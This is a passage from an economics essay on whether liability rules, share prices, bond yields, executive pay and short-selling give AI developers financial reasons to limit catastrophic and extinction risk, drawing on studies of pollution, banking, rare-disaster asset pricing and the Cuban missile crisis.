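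The plants polluted more because they had cut back on precautions, not because they were making more. Production and employment hardly changed, but pollution-reducing changes to equipment and chemical processes fell by 15–17%. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, stayed at the same level. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, and in groups whose parent was near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. They were also stronger where managers' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. These results fit the theory that people take less care when someone else will bear the worst losses.

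Investors also responded to the change, with shares in the most exposed parent companies rising about 1% more than market movements would explain around the time the Supreme Court heard arguments in the case. Share prices can therefore respond to a legal rule that matters only if a subsidiary goes bankrupt, probably years later. But in this case, investors rewarded companies for being able to leave more of the cost to others.

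An increase of 5–9% is modest. Permits, inspections and local opinion also restrain polluters, and *Bestfoods* did not remove those. It is uncertain how far the result applies to AI, because routine pollution happens every year and inspectors can measure it, while a catastrophe may give managers no feedback until it occurs. Managers who respond to a likely clean-up bill might ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin.

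Companies can also respond to heavier liability by moving hazardous work into separate firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that between 1967 and 1980, small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous American industries than in industry generally. They attributed this to companies trying to avoid liability for injuries that take years to appear. A small firm has few assets to lose, and it can close before its victims discover that they are ill. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the data do not show how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. They also mention that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Shell planned to hire independent contractors to carry its crude oil.

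A more recent study of chemical companies found that each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary, *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The extra layers may not cause the emissions, since companies may put plants that were already dirty further down the hierarchy.

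A company with almost no assets can't afford to train a leading AI model. But a developer could license its finished model to small companies that run it in hospitals or power grids, or pay a contractor to do dangerous tests. If courts then held only the smaller company responsible, stricter liability would shift the risk to that company without reducing it.

### Charter value

A company may also be careful because its business is worth keeping. Economists use the term charter value for the future profits a bank expects because it holds a licence, or charter, that few competitors have. The bank loses those profits if it fails. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that growing competition had made American bank charters less valuable and so encouraged banks to take more risk, contributing to the many failures of the 1980s. He estimated charter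 value using the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Good management might explain part of this pattern, because it can make a bank both valuable and safe.

A trillion-dollar AI developer has an enormous charter value in this sense, since most of its price reflects profits it has not yet earned. Whether this makes it careful depends on what it could gain by taking a risk. Let V be the value of the company, p the chance that an early launch destroys it, and G the amount by which the launch raises its value if nothing goes wrong. Shareholders gain on average from launching early if:

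(1 − p) × G > p × V

Suppose p is 1% and G is $5 billion. If a company worth $1 trillion launched, it would lose an expected $10 billion and gain an expected $4.95 billion, so it should wait. A company worth $50 billion would lose only an expected $0.5 billion for the same gain, so it should launch. Charter value restrains a bank in the same way, because a gamble of a given size is less tempting when the bank has a more valuable franchise to lose.

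Now suppose that an early launch would raise either company's value by 5%. The trillion-dollar company would have an expected gain of $49.5 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion. The smaller one would have an expected gain of about $2.5 billion and an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Both should launch. A company's value no longer affects the decision because the gain and the loss are both proportional to it.

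AI valuations probably resemble the second case more than the first. A bank with a protected local market could keep its profits by avoiding risk. An AI developer's expected profits depend largely on having a model as good as its rivals', so a delay may also reduce V. A high valuation still gives the developer's owners a strong reason to avoid accidents that bring no commercial benefit, such as theft of the model through poor security, but less reason to turn down a profitable risk. A high valuation can also disappear quickly, which would weaken the owners' incentive to be careful.

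### Unlimited liability and how investors might avoid it

If limited liability causes the problem, the most direct remedy is to abolish it for this kind of harm, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991. Shareholders would remain protected from a company's ordinary debts, because lenders can negotiate their own terms. But if a company injured people and could not pay the damages, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the unpaid damages, even if other shareholders could not pay their portions.

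If courts awarded $10 trillion against an AI developer worth $1 trillion, and the company paid $1 trillion of it, an investor who had held $10,000 of its shares would owe another $90,000. Many investors facing that risk would pay much less for the shares, or sell them to someone with fewer assets to lose.

The law professor Joseph Grundfest centered his objection on such sales in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992). As Hansmann and Kraakman describe his argument, investors whom courts could not reach would specialize in the shares of dangerous companies, and everyone else would hold safer ones. Both groups could then use other financial contracts to restore their earlier mix of risk and return. The shareholders who owed victims money would be abroad, have no assets, or each owe too little to be worth suing. Companies could also raise money by selling securities that behave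 like shares but are not legally shares, such as bonds that convert into shares.

In their reply, *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) accepted that investors would try to escape liability but thought the law could stop most of them. Courts, which had handled similar schemes under double liability, could treat disguised shares as real ones when a company had used them to avoid liability. Replacing even 90% of a company's shares with other securities might save its owners nothing if thousands of the remaining shareholders could still pay. Congress could send all claims from a disaster to a single court and make shareholders who refused to pay cover the cost of collection.

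They found foreign shareholders the hardest case, and suggested requiring that perhaps 60% of the shareholders in a hazardous industry be American residents or other investors whom American courts could reach. They admitted that the number was arbitrary and that the rule would need more work to stop foreigners from investing through American shell funds. AI developers already present this problem, since foreign sovereign wealth funds have bought stakes in several of them.

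Later critics have looked for a liability rule that involves fewer defendants. In *Against Limited Liability*, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki proposes holding liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, even if they later sold their shares. This would usually take one lawsuit instead of thousands. The proposal fits the evidence from banks that liability works best on people who make the decisions, but it would leave most of the damages from a catastrophe unpaid.

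The worked example from the previous section shows how much shareholders' incentive to take precautions depends on how much of the debt can be collected. A disaster with a yearly probability of 0.1% would leave a company worth $1 trillion owing $10 trillion. Better security would halve the probability, and a shutdown system would cut the sum owed to $2 trillion. Each precaution costs $5 billion a year. The table shows how much shareholders would save each year from each one under four liability rules. It bases double liability on the market value of the shares, because par value is now often a fraction of a cent.

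| Liability rule | Most that shareholders could lose | Saving from better security | Saving from the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Double liability | $2 trillion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Unlimited liability, half of the unpaid damages collected | $5.5 trillion | $2.75 billion | $4 billion |
| Unlimited liability, all of the unpaid damages collected | $10 trillion | $5 billion | $8 billion |

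If courts collected only half of the unpaid damages, roughly the rate bank regulators achieved under double liability, neither precaution would pay for itself.

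## Can markets price a loss that leaves no one to pay?

Shareholders' liability is worth little if a disaster also ruins the shareholders, and extinction would leave no one to pay or make a claim. Investors might still react in advance, since either disaster would hurt them. But the two risks affect prices differently, because an extra dollar is worth more than usual to people who have lost much of their income in a survivable catastrophe, and nothing after extinction.

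### Losses that arrive together

Suppose an investor spreads money equally over 500 companies, each with a 1% chance of becoming worthless in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, about five companies fail each year and the investor loses about 1%. A loss of more than 3% would happen less than once in ten thousand years. If instead a single disaster would ruin all 500, the average loss is still 1% a year, but the investor has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Buying shares in another 500 companies exposed to the same disaster would not reduce that risk.

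Most shares fall somewhere between these extremes. For n equal holdings, each with variance v and with a correlation of c between any two of them:

variance of the portfolio = v × (c + (1 − c) ÷ n)

As n grows, the term divided by n shrinks towards zero, leaving v × c, which is the systematic risk. With a correlation of 0.3, returns on a portfolio of 500 shares vary only about 2% less than those on a portfolio of 50. Insurers have the same difficulty, which limits how much cover they can sell against a disaster that hits all their customers at once.

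An investor who cannot diversify a loss away will pay extra for anything that does well when the loss occurs. In standard models, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures the investor's risk aversion. If γ is 4 and a disaster cuts everyone's consumption by a third, an extra dollar is worth about five times as much afterwards as before, since (2/3)^−4 ≈ 5.

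The table applies this to three assets that each make one payment next year, when there is a 1% chance of disaster. It leaves out ordinary interest.

| Asset | Pays in a normal year | Pays in a disaster | Value today if the disaster is survivable | Value today if it is extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | $100 | $100 | $104.06 | $99 |
| Share that the disaster makes worthless | $100 | Nothing | $99 | $99 |
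| Disaster insurance | Nothing | $100 | $5.06 | Nothing |

The insurance pays $1 on average but is worth $5 if people survive to collect it. The safe bond is worth more than $100 for the same reason, so fear of a survivable disaster lowers safe interest rates. That fear also widens the gap between the return on safe bonds and the return investors demand on shares.

Robert Barro used this reasoning in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) to explain why shares had earned so much more than safe government debt. He used the world wars and the Great Depression to estimate how often economies collapse and how far they fall. Jessica Wachter extended the model in 2013 by letting the probability of disaster change over time. In her version, share prices fall whenever investors grow more afraid of a disaster, even if none follows, which helps explain why share prices swing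 more than dividends do.

These models give some reason to think that markets could price an economy-wide AI catastrophe even if no court assigned blame for it. But the extra return investors demand on a share depends on how badly the company would fare in the disaster, whoever caused it. An engineered epidemic would reduce air travel, so investors would demand a higher return on airline shares. The developer whose model helped to create the pathogen might keep most of its customers. If demand for its products rose during the epidemic, its shares would be a partial hedge, and investors would accept a lower return on them. Prices could therefore reflect the danger fully without giving that developer any reason to prevent it.

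### Extinction as a higher discount rate

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, assume that investors place no value on payments that would arrive after human extinction. Under this assumption, no hedge against extinction is worth buying, as the last column of the table shows. The safe bond also loses its advantage over the share, because its guaranteed payment would be worthless to investors after extinction.

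The standard formula needs care here. It makes an extra dollar more valuable as consumption falls, so treating extinction as zero consumption would make that dollar infinitely valuable. Extinction has to enter as the end of all valuation. Every future payment then counts for less, in proportion to the chance that nobody will be there to receive it. If h is the yearly probability of extinction, or hazard, an investor who would otherwise demand a return of r demands roughly r + h. For a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate g:

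price = next year's dividend ÷ (r + h − g)

With no hazard, and with r exceeding g by 4 percentage points, the share sells for 25 times its dividend. A hazard of 1% a year lowers the price by a fifth, to 20 times the dividend, even though the dividends the company is expected to pay if the world survives don't change. If the hazard lasted only ten years, the price would be about 23 times the dividend.

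The hazard reduces the value of all payments due on the same date by the same proportion, but it reduces distant payments more than near ones. A fast-growing company whose discount rate exceeds its dividend growth rate by only 2 percentage points would sell for 50 times its dividend without the hazard and 33 times with it, a fall of a third. AI developers' expected profits lie mostly in the future, so they should be among the companies most sensitive to extinction risk.

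Even so, a developer can gain from adding to the risk. Suppose it launches a product that raises the hazard from zero to 0.1% a year. A typical share falls from 25 times its dividend to 24.4, and all assets of this kind lose about 2.4% of their value. If the product also raises the developer's dividends by a fifth, its shares rise by about 17%, though any dividend increase above 2.5% would be enough to leave its owners better off. With the one-fifth increase, a diversified owner with 5% of a portfolio in the developer would lose about 1.5%, and would gain only if the developer made up more than an eighth of the portfolio.

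An investor who fears that the product could kill everyone might still buy the shares, because one person's purchase has almost no effect on that risk. If they expect the shares to rise 17%, they have a financial reason to buy even if they would vote to ban the product.

### What people would pay to survive

A 2.4% fall in asset prices also leaves out most of what people stand to lose, because it reflects only the money they would not live to spend. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. By the same measure, an extra 0.1% annual risk of death is equivalent to losing $10,000 per person each year. The fall in asset prices would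 reduce a $200,000 shareholding by about $4,900, once, and would not reflect the same risk of death to people who own no shares.

Jones then asks how much a society should spend on prevention if it cares only about people now alive. In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of output. The average across simulations with other values is above 8%, though the best level can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little good. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* questions how well such spending can be defined, since most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops.

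In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones weighed growth directly against the risk. In his model, society chooses how long to keep using AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly extinction risk δ. In the version Lashkari sets out, society should stop when a year of life is worth g ÷ δ times a year's consumption. That ratio is about six today and rises as people get richer. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

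How soon society reaches that point depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and society should continue for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, and society should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Jones also found that larger risks can be worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes.

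Some investors who accept a high risk may therefore have a real preference for growth. But in Jones's models, the same person benefits from the growth and bears the risk. A developer's owners, by contrast, receive a large part of the extra profit, while each bears no more of the risk than anyone else.

### Reading the risk from interest rates

If extinction risk acts like a higher discount rate, it should raise interest rates across the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post in January 2023. They started from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

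r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth of consumption, ρ combines impatience and the chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. People who expect to die soon or to become far richer have little reason to save. They would lend less, so borrowers would have to pay higher interest rates.

Their model gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% after 2036. On arrival, it had a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raised growth to 30% a year. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never came. The actual US 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors either did not expect such AI for decades or were badly mistaken.

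Even if the argument is right, interest rates reveal little about catastrophe. Raising the probability of human extinction from AI from zero to 100% moved the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because explosive growth has nearly as large an effect as extinction. *Pricing Transformative AI*, the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, shows that "doom" and a world without scarcity have identical effects on asset prices in their model, because money is useless both to the dead and to people who already have everything they want. The risk of a survivable catastrophe lowers rates, since people save as a precaution. A low interest rate could therefore mean that investors see little danger, or that they fear both extinction and a survivable catastrophe and the two effects cancel out.

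Most of the evidence that people behave as the theory predicts comes from individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds evidence that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. It also explains that share prices are a poorer guide because faster growth raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

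An investor who thought interest rates too low could bet on a rise, for example by selling government bonds short. The bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If extinction came without warning, prices would never correct. Borrowing avoids that problem. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and few people would take on debts that would ruin them if they survived.

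### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how US government bond yields changed around AI news. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls when the price rises. The 2026 revision of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

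The releases often came close together, so the researchers used a regression to separate their effects on yields, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce such large changes.

Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, whereas rising fear of extinction should raise them. Chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side, after a correction for testing many bonds. With the 30-day window the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck.

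The researchers also sorted the releases by how predictions of when general AI will arrive changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 17 releases, the median forecast moved closer, and the fall in yields around these was clearer. Chance alone would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time in the short window and 4% of the time in the long one. Yields did not change detectably around the 13 releases for which the forecast moved further away.

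In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth or 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or the end of scarcity. Over 30 releases, the drop in that probability adds up to 2.93 points. Investors would therefore have to have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, and it would be odd for them to consider these outcomes so much less likely as AI advanced.

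Andrews and Farboodi tested whether beliefs about extreme outcomes could fully explain the change in bond yields by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for longer-dated bonds, so something else was affecting yields. Lower expected inflation is one possibility.

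Economists have proposed several other explanations.

- Unequal gains. AI may enrich people who own shares while reducing the wages of those who rely on safe bonds. In a model summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero although growth rises from 2% to 11%. Its author, Caleb Maresca, had earlier reached the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, has households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%.
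- More saving. Rich households save a larger part of their gains, and Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that an AI boom can lower interest rates this way.
- Safer government debt. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make default less likely. The price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this.
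- Fear of a survivable disaster, which makes safe payments more valuable.

AI also affects interest rates in ways unrelated to beliefs about its long-term impact. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that spending on data centers pushes rates up, though weaker housing investment has offset this for now. The study of yields is good evidence that bond investors respond to AI progress, but not that they have priced in a catastrophe. On the simplest reading, their fear of extinction fell with each release.

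### AI shares as a hedge against AI

People who fear losing their income to AI might buy AI shares as protection. Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board develops this idea in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which models a sudden jump in AI productivity, or singularity. The jump raises total consumption by 50%, but a typical household's share halves, so the household ends up with 25% less. The owners of private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and companies that do not exist yet, take the rest. Households cannot buy that capital, but they can buy listed AI shares.

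Before the singularity, AI companies pay 15% of all dividends. Afterwards they pay 32% of a total that is 50% larger, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the poorer household. AI shares therefore pay the most when an extra dollar is most valuable. The model also assumes that consumption normally grows at 2% a year and that households value next year's well-being at 96% of this year's.

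| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Extinction risk narrows this gap because it replaces some of the survivable singularities in which AI stocks would have paid off as a hedge. With a 20% chance that the singularity kills everyone, the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

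In the model, doubling the yearly chance of a harmful but survivable singularity from 0.5% to 1% raises the price of AI shares from 15.5 to 26.5 times their dividends. A developer that made the event more likely could then raise money more cheaply, partly from people trying to protect themselves against the developer's success. Markets would be pricing the risk correctly but rewarding companies for increasing it instead of disciplining them.

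It is uncertain whether this happens in real markets. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But both indexes contain AI companies, and part of the difference comes from higher earnings. Optimism about profits would produce the same pattern without any hedging. The premium should shrink as private developers list their shares, since households could then buy some of the capital that is unavailable to them in the model.

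AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the paper. Chen supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. In a preface written without AI, Chen warns that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. It concerns households that cannot hedge and so choose to block AI even when its total benefits exceed its costs. The proposition holds without extinction risk, which the outline should have left out of that part, but the agents assigned to find mistakes missed the problem. The valuations in the table do not depend on the proposition.

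### The Cuban missile crisis

Investors faced a comparable danger in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The S&P 500 was little changed over the 13 days of the standoff, according to FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017). *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2020) likewise describes the effect on American, Canadian and Mexican shares as relatively limited at first glance, and reports a sustained recovery after the crisis.

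Investors may have judged correctly that neither side would start a war. The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) takes this view, and also suggests that investors had seen trouble coming, because shares had fallen more than 20% in the preceding months. That fall came too early to be good evidence about the missiles. The peaceful outcome also doesn't prove that the risk was small. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary at the time, later credited luck with preventing a nuclear war.

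Markets can stay calm despite a terrible risk. Econlib (2017) argues that even a 1% increase in the chance of nuclear war would make the crisis one of the worst events in American history. If that war meant extinction, the discount-rate argument implies that share prices would fall by only about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Even that fall assumes that investors would sell their shares to spend the money immediately. Someone who moved the money into a bank account for two weeks would gain nothing, because the deposit would be as worthless as the shares after an extinction.

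Differences between companies' returns are more informative than the index. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, compared companies by headquarters location and found lower returns for those in areas that experts and the public thought more likely to be destroyed. Such a difference makes sense only if investors expected some companies, and some shareholders, to survive. Surveys from the time suggest they did, since investors generally believed the country could recover from a nuclear war. Finer combined those survey answers with a model of share prices and concluded that the market as a whole had still reacted too little.

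## Do investors look far enough ahead to care?

Critics of the stock market often complain of short-termism, a preference for quick results over larger, later ones. Applied to AI risk, the complaint combines three claims: investors discount the future too heavily, managers put the next quarter's results ahead of the long term, and people who foresee a disaster cannot profit from saying so. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the one about discounting applies least well to AI companies.

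### Profits many years away

Investors who cared only about next year would not pay much for an AI developer. Those who valued Anthropic at $350 billion were betting that AI would do work that companies now pay people to do, according to The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software*. By July 2026 the company was heading for a share sale that might value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

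Even an ordinary growing company gets most of its value from the distant future. If investors demand an 8% return and dividends grow by 4% a year, about 69% of the share price comes from dividends more than ten years away. With 6% growth it is 83%.

Investors also anticipate losses. They cut the value of software companies by more than $400 billion in one week of February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that might replace the companies' products (Axios' *AI wiped out $400 billion this week* (2026)). At that point, the companies still had most of the business they stood to lose.

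The Harvard law professor Mark Roe doubts that short-termism does much damage anywhere in the economy. Columbia University's *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* (2019) summarizes his argument that American spending on research has grown faster than the economy and that the companies with the highest valuations are the most oriented to the future. American companies have cut their investment in equipment since the late 1970s. But in *Looking for the Economy‐Wide Effects of Stock Market Short‐Termism* (2021), Roe would expect a steeper decline in the United States than in Europe and Japan if stock-market pressure were the cause, because large companies there depend less on stock markets. He concludes that the economy-wide data do not clearly support the complaint about short-termism.

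*Why Stock Market Short-Termism Is Not the Problem in the US* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) explains the argument in Roe's book that the social problems people blame on short-termism have other causes. Oil companies, for example, spend a decade or more developing a field and still do serious environmental damage, which *Markets are too short term. Myth or reality?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) does not attribute to a focus on quarterly results. An owner with unlimited patience would have no more financial reason than an impatient one to prevent harm that never becomes a cost to the company.

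Heavier discounting would somewhat reduce the effect of a possible disaster on share prices. In the earlier extinction example, a yearly hazard of 0.1% took 2.4% off the price of a typical share. If investors were impatient enough to demand another 5 percentage points of return, the same hazard would take off only 1.1%. But that impatience would also cut the share price from about 25 times the dividend to 11 times, and people who pay very high prices for AI companies do not seem to be discounting that heavily.

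### Selling before the disaster

An investor can take a long view of profits and still neglect a rare loss, because most investors expect to sell their shares to someone else. Suppose a share would sell for $100 if there were no risk of disaster, again with an 8% return and 4% growth. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year of making the share worthless, someone who planned to keep it forever would pay about $80.

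Someone who plans to sell in two years has only a 2% chance of owning the share when the disaster happens. They will pay about $98 if they expect the next buyer to ignore the danger, but only $80 if they expect that buyer to allow for it, because the resale price will then be lower. A series of short-term owners can therefore price a distant danger as fully as a permanent owner would, but only if each expects the next one to allow for it.

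Growth in profits depends less on this expectation. A buyer in two years will have two more years of sales figures and will pay more if they are good, but will probably know little more than today's owner about a disaster with a 1% yearly chance.

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected share sale, people inside the company warned publicly that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said investors were not asking whether a company might end civilization (Axios, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). An investor who was privately alarmed by these warnings would therefore have had little reason to expect other investors to pay less for the shares later.

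Some investors thought the danger was good for AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Others worried that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their shares. That dilution could happen within two years, so even short-term owners have a reason to price the risk. Mark Malek, an investment manager quoted by Axios, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. He compared such failures to the faulty software update that cost the security company CrowdStrike a good part of its market value.

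### Managers and the next quarter

The evidence that managers act for the short term is stronger, and much of it comes from managers themselves. For *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 senior financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed 22 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. Some 55% would delay a new project even if the delay somewhat reduced the company's value, and 78% would give up value to make earnings smoother.

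The survey also described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance that they would go ahead at 80% if their earnings would still match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make them miss the forecast by ten cents a share. One interviewed executive's company had enough money for four very valuable long-term projects but took up only two, because the executive feared missing the next few quarters' targets.

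Most interviewees were thinking more about their careers than their bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. They believed investors see narrowly missing a target as a sign of hidden trouble, because any well-run company should be able to find the money to avoid it.

Safety work at an AI company is much like maintenance. The company pays for it now, and if it succeeds, nothing visible happens. A manager who would postpone repairs to meet a target might also shorten safety testing.

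These answers describe what executives said they would do, rather than what they did. Only about one in ten of the executives contacted replied, and Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) acknowledge in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* that respondents might have repeated explanations they learned in business school. But executives had little reason to invent an unflattering account of themselves.

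The result applies less clearly to AI developers. Unprofitable and younger companies in the survey cared less about earnings, and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that investors in AI companies focus on their revenue opportunity. A developer under pressure to increase revenue could spend heavily on safety staff and still refuse to delay a launch.

Pay can shorten or lengthen a manager's horizon. Companies often promise managers shares that vest, or become theirs to sell, after a set period. Suppose a manager has shares worth $10 million and is considering a cut to safety testing. The cut would raise the share price by 1% but add a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and other investors would not notice the added danger.

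The cut earns the manager about $50,000 on average if they can sell after one year, but costs them about $150,000 if the shares vest after five years. The gain becomes a loss at about two years.

Graham and colleagues relay a proposal for longer vesting periods, and want boards to ask which large projects managers turned down and why. Roe (2022) cautions that findings about particular companies, such as those whose managers have options that vest quickly, may not apply to the whole economy. This objection matters less than usual for catastrophic risk, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

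Longer vesting periods would not make managers account for harm to outsiders. Large shareholdings do not guarantee caution either, since bank executives had them before 2008 and still took large risks.

### Betting against a dangerous company

In principle, a few well-informed investors could correct a price that everyone else gets wrong. If they think a share is overpriced, they can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. They profit if the price has fallen by then. Their selling pushes the price down towards what they think the share is worth.

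Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain why such investors often fail to correct prices. (Arbitrage strictly means buying something cheaply in one market while selling the same thing for more in another, but economists also use the word for riskier bets against wrong prices.) The people who understand these trades mostly invest other people's money. Their clients cannot judge the strategy, so they judge the results, and may withdraw after a loss. In a simple version of the model:

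size of the fund next year = size now × (1 + a × return)

Here a measures how strongly clients react to results. If a is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money, and the fund shrinks only by the amount it loses. If a is 2, a 25% loss halves the fund.

Suppose a fund manager with $100 million correctly believes that an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would make its shares worthless, and that the share price doesn't reflect this. The manager sells $100 million of the shares short and buys $100 million of shares in similar companies to cancel out ordinary market movements. Borrowing the developer's shares costs 1% a year, or $1 million. A 2% chance of gaining $100 million is worth $2 million a year on average, so the trade earns an average of $1 million a year after the borrowing fee.

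In 98 years out of 100, though, the fund loses $1 million. If clients leave after three losing years, the accident has only a 6% chance of happening before they go. The manager would have to keep the trade open for 34 years to have an even chance of being proved right.

The borrowing fee also determines which dangers are worth betting on. At a fee of 3%, the trade would lose $1 million a year on average even though the manager's forecast was correct. If the yearly chance of the accident were 0.1%, any fee above 0.1% would make the trade unprofitable.

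The developer's shares may also become more overpriced before the accident. If they rise by 25% while the other shares stay level, the fund loses $25 million. With a at 2, clients withdraw another $25 million. The manager now has $50 million and owes shares worth $125 million, so the fund must buy some of them back, which pushes the price up further. An accident would now bring a larger gain on each share, but the manager has less money to bet on it.

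Shleifer and Vishny describe a similar sequence among investors who bought American bank shares in 1990 and 1991 because they thought the shares were too cheap. Prices kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

AI shares are likely to be hard to arbitrage for the same reasons. Shleifer and Vishny expected arbitrage to work best in markets such as bonds, where investors can calculate values with some confidence and realize gains quickly. They expected it to work worst for volatile shares whose value takes years to become clear. Their main example was glamour stocks, which have high prices relative to earnings or assets and tend to earn low returns afterwards. Investors who bought shares that were cheap by those measures beat the S&P 500 in only about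 60% of single years, although their odds were much better over five years. A manager whose clients decide whether to stay after a year or two may not wait that long.

Some funds reduce the problem with lock-ups, contracts that stop clients from withdrawing for a set period. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates that lock-ups help, but that the average manager of a new fund still gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. A lock-up of a few years would also be short compared with the 34 years in the example.

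A short seller could avoid the wait by persuading other investors that the danger is real, since the price would then fall before any accident. This works well for accounting fraud because other people can check the evidence, but no one can easily check a 2% probability. The public warnings from inside Anthropic did little to persuade investors.

Even if the accident happens, the short seller may not get paid. The broker usually keeps the money from the original sale as security until the seller returns the shares. A cyberattack that closed the exchanges or bankrupted the broker could delay or prevent payment, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be alive to collect. In a disaster that spread through the economy, the shares the seller bought to offset market movements would also fall, cancelling much of the profit.

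### Decades without a disaster

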